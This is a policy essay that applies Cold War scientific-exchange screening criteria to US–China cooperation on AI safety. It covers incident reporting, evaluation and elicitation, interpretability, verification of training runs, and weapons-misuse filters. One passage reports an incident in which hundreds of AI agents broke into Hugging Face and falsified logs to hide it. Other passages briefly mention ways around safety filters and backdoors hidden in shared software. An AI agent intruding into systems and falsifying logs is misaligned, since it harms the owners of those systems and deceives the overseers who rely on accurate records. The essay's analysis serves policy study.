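Both governments have limited travel. In May 2020 a presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. In December 2024 Congress passed a law keeping Chinese citizens out of the non-public areas of American nuclear weapons laboratories unless the government grants a waiver. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United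 States. Like Soviet officials before them, Chinese officials seem to worry about what their own experts might reveal.

These limits separate the two research communities less than visa refusals did in 1962. A Chinese specialist who cannot enter the United States can still join a video call, meet Americans in Singapore or read their papers on the day they appear.

### How AI secrets differ

Soviet weapons designers usually needed five to ten years to use a new technology. AI developers can use a new idea much sooner, and their secrets also seem to lose value sooner. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, has found that the best open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by months. Some leading open models are Chinese, but this lag does not measure the gap between China and the United States, because companies in both countries produce both open and closed models. It is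 also only a rough guide to how long a secret lasts, because the developers of an open model may have had the same idea independently.

If a training method gives its owner a six-month lead, losing it does less lasting damage than losing a radar design. However, a rival company could put the method into its next model before anyone noticed the loss. A short delay in sharing therefore protects more than it did in the 1980s. The 60 days that the Corson panel wanted to allow for reviewing some manuscripts would cover a third of a six-month lead. Researchers could share many safety methods a few months late at little risk, but they could not delay a warning about an accident in progress.

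An AI company's most valuable secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Soviet engineers often needed years to copy an American machine, but anyone who copies the file containing the weights and has enough suitable chips can run the model immediately. Losing the weights would be much worse than losing anything a Cold War exchange visitor is known to have taken home. But they should be easier to protect from visitors, since nobody needs access to them to discuss incident reports or most kinds of testing.

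Companies hold most of these secrets. Checking whether a visitor's host had defence contracts was already a poor guide in the 1960s. It would be nearly useless for AI, because a company can train a model with military value with its own money and entirely for commercial customers.

China is also far better placed than the Soviet Union was to use what it learns. Soviet chip factories struggled to make American designs work, whereas Chinese AI developers can often build on an idea from a paper. In 2015 a team at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and were adopted by researchers everywhere. With this expertise, Chinese developers could use leaked information quickly, but they also need it less, because they may well have found the answer themselves.

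This strength means Americans could learn something in return. Jeffrey Ding has said that China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power, according to Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research. If Chinese regulators have found good ways to make companies report accidents in those industries, American officials would have a reason to ask about them. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former US officials have also argued that talks on AI safety would show Washington where China is advancing and where it is vulnerable. American intelligence officers defended the Soviet exchanges in much the same way.

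In the Cold War, other channels carried more information than scientific exchanges did, and those channels are also available to China. Anyone can read open publications, and companies can hire each other's staff. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A newer method, distillation, requires no contact with people. A developer sends a rival's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, doing this. Closing every exchange on AI safety would leave all of these channels open.

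### Which topics rivals could share

Ding distinguishes simple nuclear locks, which officials could describe in a speech, from complex safety systems, which required joint engineering work. AI fits this pattern only in part, because a complex safety method may consist mainly of computer code, which one side can hand over without anyone spending a year at the other's laboratory. That makes sharing easier, but it also reduces the giver's control over how much the other side receives.

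Bucknall and colleagues offer the most detailed assessment of which AI safety topics rivals could share. They look for four risks:

- the work makes AI more capable everywhere;
- it helps the rival more than it helps the country sharing it;
- it exposes other secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid or in computer networks;
- it gives the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

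They apply these tests to verification, protocols (shared rules and best practices), infrastructure (such as shared software or computers), and the evaluation of AI systems. They do not rule out cooperation in any of these areas, but verification and protocols seem easier to them.

Their case for protocols is partly true by definition, because they assume that rivals would write down only what both already know. Such protocols would reveal very little, but they might not make anyone much safer either. They also chose not to examine the benefits of cooperation in each area, so their ranking shows where the risk is lower but not where cooperation would be most worthwhile. Two of them worked at the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety and so has a stake in showing that such cooperation can be safe. They are still candid about the risks, and they supply much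 of the material a sceptic could use against their case.

### Applying the Corson criteria

The Corson panel would have allowed limits on unclassified research only if it met four criteria. The table applies them to AI, with China in place of the Soviet Union. It lists each topic in its ordinary form, and most in a more sensitive form as well. No government has used the criteria in this way, and several of the answers are judgement calls.

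| What Americans might share | Moves fast into use? | Military use, or production technique? | Near-term military gain for China? | No unguarded source elsewhere? | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notice that an incident has happened | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| A full account of an unrepaired flaw | Yes | Yes | Probably | Often | Usually |
| Tests for bias or false statements | Yes | No | No | No | No |
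| Unpublished ways to bring out a model's hacking skills | Yes | Yes | Probably | Often | Usually |
| Interpretability research on open models | Yes | Rarely | None known | No | No |
| General methods of checking the size of a training run | Not yet | Rarely | No | No | No |
| Details of advanced chips and data-centre security | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Mostly | Case by case |
| General design of safeguards against weapons misuse | Yes | Sometimes | Unlikely | No | No |
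| Known ways around those safeguards | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Often | Usually |

The two governments have made the most progress on incident reports. In July 2026, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably focus on serious harm, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

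Suppose that American agents did this to a hospital in China. A useful first warning would give the time, the networks affected, the company responsible and the way to cut the agents off. The warning would be urgent, and the Americans might be the only ones with the information, but it would not help China build or improve a weapon. It would therefore fail the second and third criteria. A full technical account would explain which software flaw the agents had found and how they had used it. Chinese military hackers could use that to attack any American system with the same flaw, so the account could meet all four criteria until engineers repaired the flaw. Officials could send the warning at once and the full account later.

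But a short warning might not be enough to calm a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not carrying out a deliberate attack. To prove its innocence, a government might have to show internal logs, which would reveal how the agents worked. The criteria help officials decide what to hold back at the start, but in a real emergency they might reasonably disclose more.

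Evaluation methods range from harmless to very sensitive. A test of whether a model makes false statements in Mandarin or English has no obvious military use, and many such tests are already public. The British government's AI safety institute has published Inspect, a software package for running evaluations, so withholding a similar American tool would achieve little. Ordinary evaluation methods therefore fail the last three criteria.

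The sensitive part is elicitation, the methods testers use to find out the most a model can do. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its performance on many tasks. A tester who shares such a trick with a rival also shows it how to get more out of its own models. This example is only four words long, whereas a Cold War visitor might have needed months to pick up know-how. An unpublished trick that improved a model's ability to attack computer networks could meet every criterion. A good test of dangerous abilities could also help a developer who wanted those abilities, by showing whether he was making progress.

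Bessent's plan to exchange best practices for testing models before release therefore covers one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. Comparing when companies test, who checks the results and what happens when a model fails would be fairly safe. Officials would take a much greater risk if they exchanged methods of testing for hacking or weapons skills.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Researchers hope to use it to detect, for example, whether a model is hiding its reasons for an action. The field moves quickly, so it probably meets the first criterion, but most of the work has no direct military use or close connection with production. American companies and universities publish much of their research, and Chinese researchers can study open models themselves. Interpretability fails at least the third and fourth criteria.

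Some interpretability findings could do harm, since a method that locates the part of a model responsible for refusing dangerous requests might also help someone disable it. But a Chinese military laboratory with its own model would hardly need American help to remove the safeguards. Joint work on a closed American model would be riskier, because researchers usually need access to a model's weights to study its inner workings. They could avoid that risk by working on open models.

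Methods of verifying training limits would let one country check another's claims about how it trained a model, such as how much computing power it used. These methods are still at an early stage, so they arguably fail the first criterion. Measuring the size of a training run does not make the model better. Bucknall and colleagues compare such checks with the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI inspector could likewise use an agreed instrument that reports only the amount of computing.

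Building that instrument could reveal more than using it. Engineers who put a verification device inside a chip may need to know a lot about how the chip works, and inspectors in a data centre might notice its security systems and their weaknesses. American companies and their allies guard the most advanced chip technology closely, so such details could meet the fourth criterion as well as the second. Bucknall and colleagues point to proposals for devices that work independently of the chip's design, which would avoid some of this exposure.

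The Corson criteria also miss one danger in joint verification because they cover only what a rival might learn. A Chinese or American engineer could secretly build a flaw into the verification system so that his own government could cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the system openly and paying outsiders to find faults in it. This risk was smaller for American engineers in the Joint Verification Experiment because each side brought its own instruments.

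One safeguard against people using AI to make weapons, such as biological ones, is a filter that recognises dangerous questions and blocks the answers. Sharing the filter's general design is unlikely to help the Chinese military, which has its own biologists and does not need an American chatbot's help. The United States would also benefit if Chinese models had good filters, because a terrorist could use a Chinese model as easily as an American one. The United States told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks for a similar reason.

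But a filter's designers have to know which questions are dangerous and which tricks get past it. Chinese hackers who learned the tricks could use American models to plan attacks. Leaking the lists of dangerous questions would create a problem that the third criterion does not cover, because the leak would most likely benefit terrorists rather than the Chinese government. Officials might want to keep those lists secret even if China would gain no military advantage from them. The officials could still compare how often filters fail and what companies do about it.

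### The case against technical cooperation

A sceptic could accept all of this and still oppose joint technical work, because safety research often makes AI more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This can make the model less likely to say harmful things, but it also makes the model better at doing what users want. If American researchers had shared it with a rival purely as a safety measure, they would also have helped that rival build a better product.

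The military version of this argument is stronger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Commanders have good reason to hesitate to rely on an unpredictable system, and research that made AI more dependable could remove that reason. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In a race that close, even a small gain from a safety exchange might matter.

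In January 2025, RAND advised that it might be safer to avoid cooperation on technical matters and to discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. Bucknall and colleagues also favour work on protocols, in which they include standards for incident reporting. They differ from RAND mainly on verification, which they consider suitable for joint research but which RAND's advice would exclude.

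Verification is the better candidate of the two kinds of technical work, because a method of measuring a training run does not make a model more dependable in battle. But American and Chinese engineers do not yet know what they would have to verify. Engineers in the Joint Verification Experiment had a treaty limit to check, so they knew what to measure and could hide almost everything else. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit on AI training, and Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. For now, researchers in each country could work on general verification methods separately and publish them. This would build less trust than joint development could, but nobody would have to reveal anything about chips.

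The sceptical argument is most persuasive against joint work on training methods, where it is hard to tell safety from performance, and much weaker against incident notices. An unreliable Chinese military AI system could start a war by accident, but making it more dependable might make it more effective as well as safer. This leaves the American government with an uncomfortable choice. Nuclear locks raised no such problem, because a lock does not make a weapon more effective.

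### Screening practices that could transfer

Officials could review AI contacts as COMEX reviewed exchange programmes, approving most after a first look. Incident notices, published research and ordinary tests would need little attention, so reviewers could concentrate on unpublished elicitation methods, chip details and ways around safeguards. Like COMEX, officials could also change a programme instead of refusing it. For instance, a Chinese visitor interested in testing could work with an open model and have no access to a company's internal network.

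The reviewers would have to understand AI well, but many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the decisions. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the incident channel would probably need its own technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The same staff could advise on visits and joint research.

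Companies would have to do most of the daily work, because they already control who enters their offices and logs into their systems. They also have more reason to cooperate than the Cold War universities did. Stanford gained nothing by keeping Nikolai Umnov away from certain laboratories, whereas an AI company that lets a visitor see its training methods may lose money. But a company may want to hide an embarrassing incident, or use security as an excuse to keep outsiders from examining its models. Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the channel would carry only what companies chose to tell their governments.

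Someone would also need to compare requests, as the State Department did with the five Soviet requests about computers in 1962. A Chinese institute could now ask three companies and two universities about different parts of the same testing method, and each might see no harm in answering. An office in Washington could spot the pattern only if the hosts reported the requests they received. Universities would probably resist a general duty to report on foreign colleagues, as they did in the 1950s. Asking for reports only about unpublished work in a few named subjects would be easier and would fit better with Directive 189, Reagan's 1985 order protecting fundamental research.

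Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In AI safety exchanges, reciprocity would need a new form, because matching the number of visitors would achieve little. Americans can already download open Chinese models, so access to those would give them little in exchange for a disclosure. They know less about how Chinese companies test models before release and what accidents those companies have had. A fair rule would exchange like for like, with one side's incident records matched by the other's.

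The Corson panel suggested that the host country invite at least half the visitors by name, and this would work for scientific meetings on AI safety. American organisers could choose Chinese researchers based on their published work and accept fewer of Beijing's nominees. The Chinese government could still stop the invited researchers from travelling, as it reportedly has with some AI experts.

Debriefing could also work in US–China exchanges if it stayed voluntary and officials did not hide it. American participants might report what they had learned about Chinese testing or accidents, which would give Washington some of the insight the former officials want. But Chinese scientists would speak less freely if they thought every remark would reach an intelligence agency. It would therefore help if organisers agreed in advance which notes participants may pass on, and refused any assignment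 from an intelligence service.

The most useful addition would be a follow-up check on what Chinese researchers learned from the exchanges, a kind of check COMEX apparently never did. Reviewers could record what Americans disclosed in a sample of exchanges, including some that had raised no concern. A year later, people outside the screening office should look for signs of those disclosures in Chinese papers and open models, since the reviewers have an interest in finding that their screening worked. The checkers could not always tell whether Chinese researchers had borrowed an idea or found it themselves, but they would have better evidence than American officials had about the Soviet exchanges.

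Some Cold War controls would not be worth reviving. A 25-mile limit on visitors' travel makes little sense when they can attend meetings online. Restricting safety research to US citizens would exclude many of the people now doing it, including Chinese-born scientists American companies depend on.

### Weak inferences from the Soviet case

Officials attributed only a small share of Soviet technology gains to exchanges, but AI exchanges might leak more than this record suggests. The Cold War estimates probably missed know-how, and Chinese AI companies are much better than Soviet industry was at using what they obtain. The finding that other channels mattered more than exchanges is more likely to hold for AI. A rival can gain far more from theft, hiring and distillation than from a discussion of incident reports, and can use those channels without an exchange.

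The Soviet practice of giving visiting scientists intelligence assignments is equally weak evidence that China does the same. China's intelligence law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so the state can demand a report from a returning researcher. A similar Soviet power led Amos Wylie to treat every Soviet visitor as an agent in 1962. But a power to question people is poor evidence of how often officials use it, or of whether they ask anything useful. Chinese researchers also travel for many more reasons than Soviet ones could, including jobs with American companies and degrees that their families pay for.

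The nuclear locks, a popular precedent for sharing AI safety measures, are a good model for telling China that a certain safeguard exists and works while withholding its design. They are a much less useful model for joint research, in which both sides would have to exchange details over months or years.

Ding and RAND both draw on the Cold War to argue that earlier contact between experts makes later cooperation easier. This is plausible, and a reason to begin with dull subjects such as the definition of an incident. But politics still interrupted the Soviet exchanges and the later visits between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. Researchers therefore cannot count on contact to prevent a political break, though knowing each other may make it easier to start again afterward.
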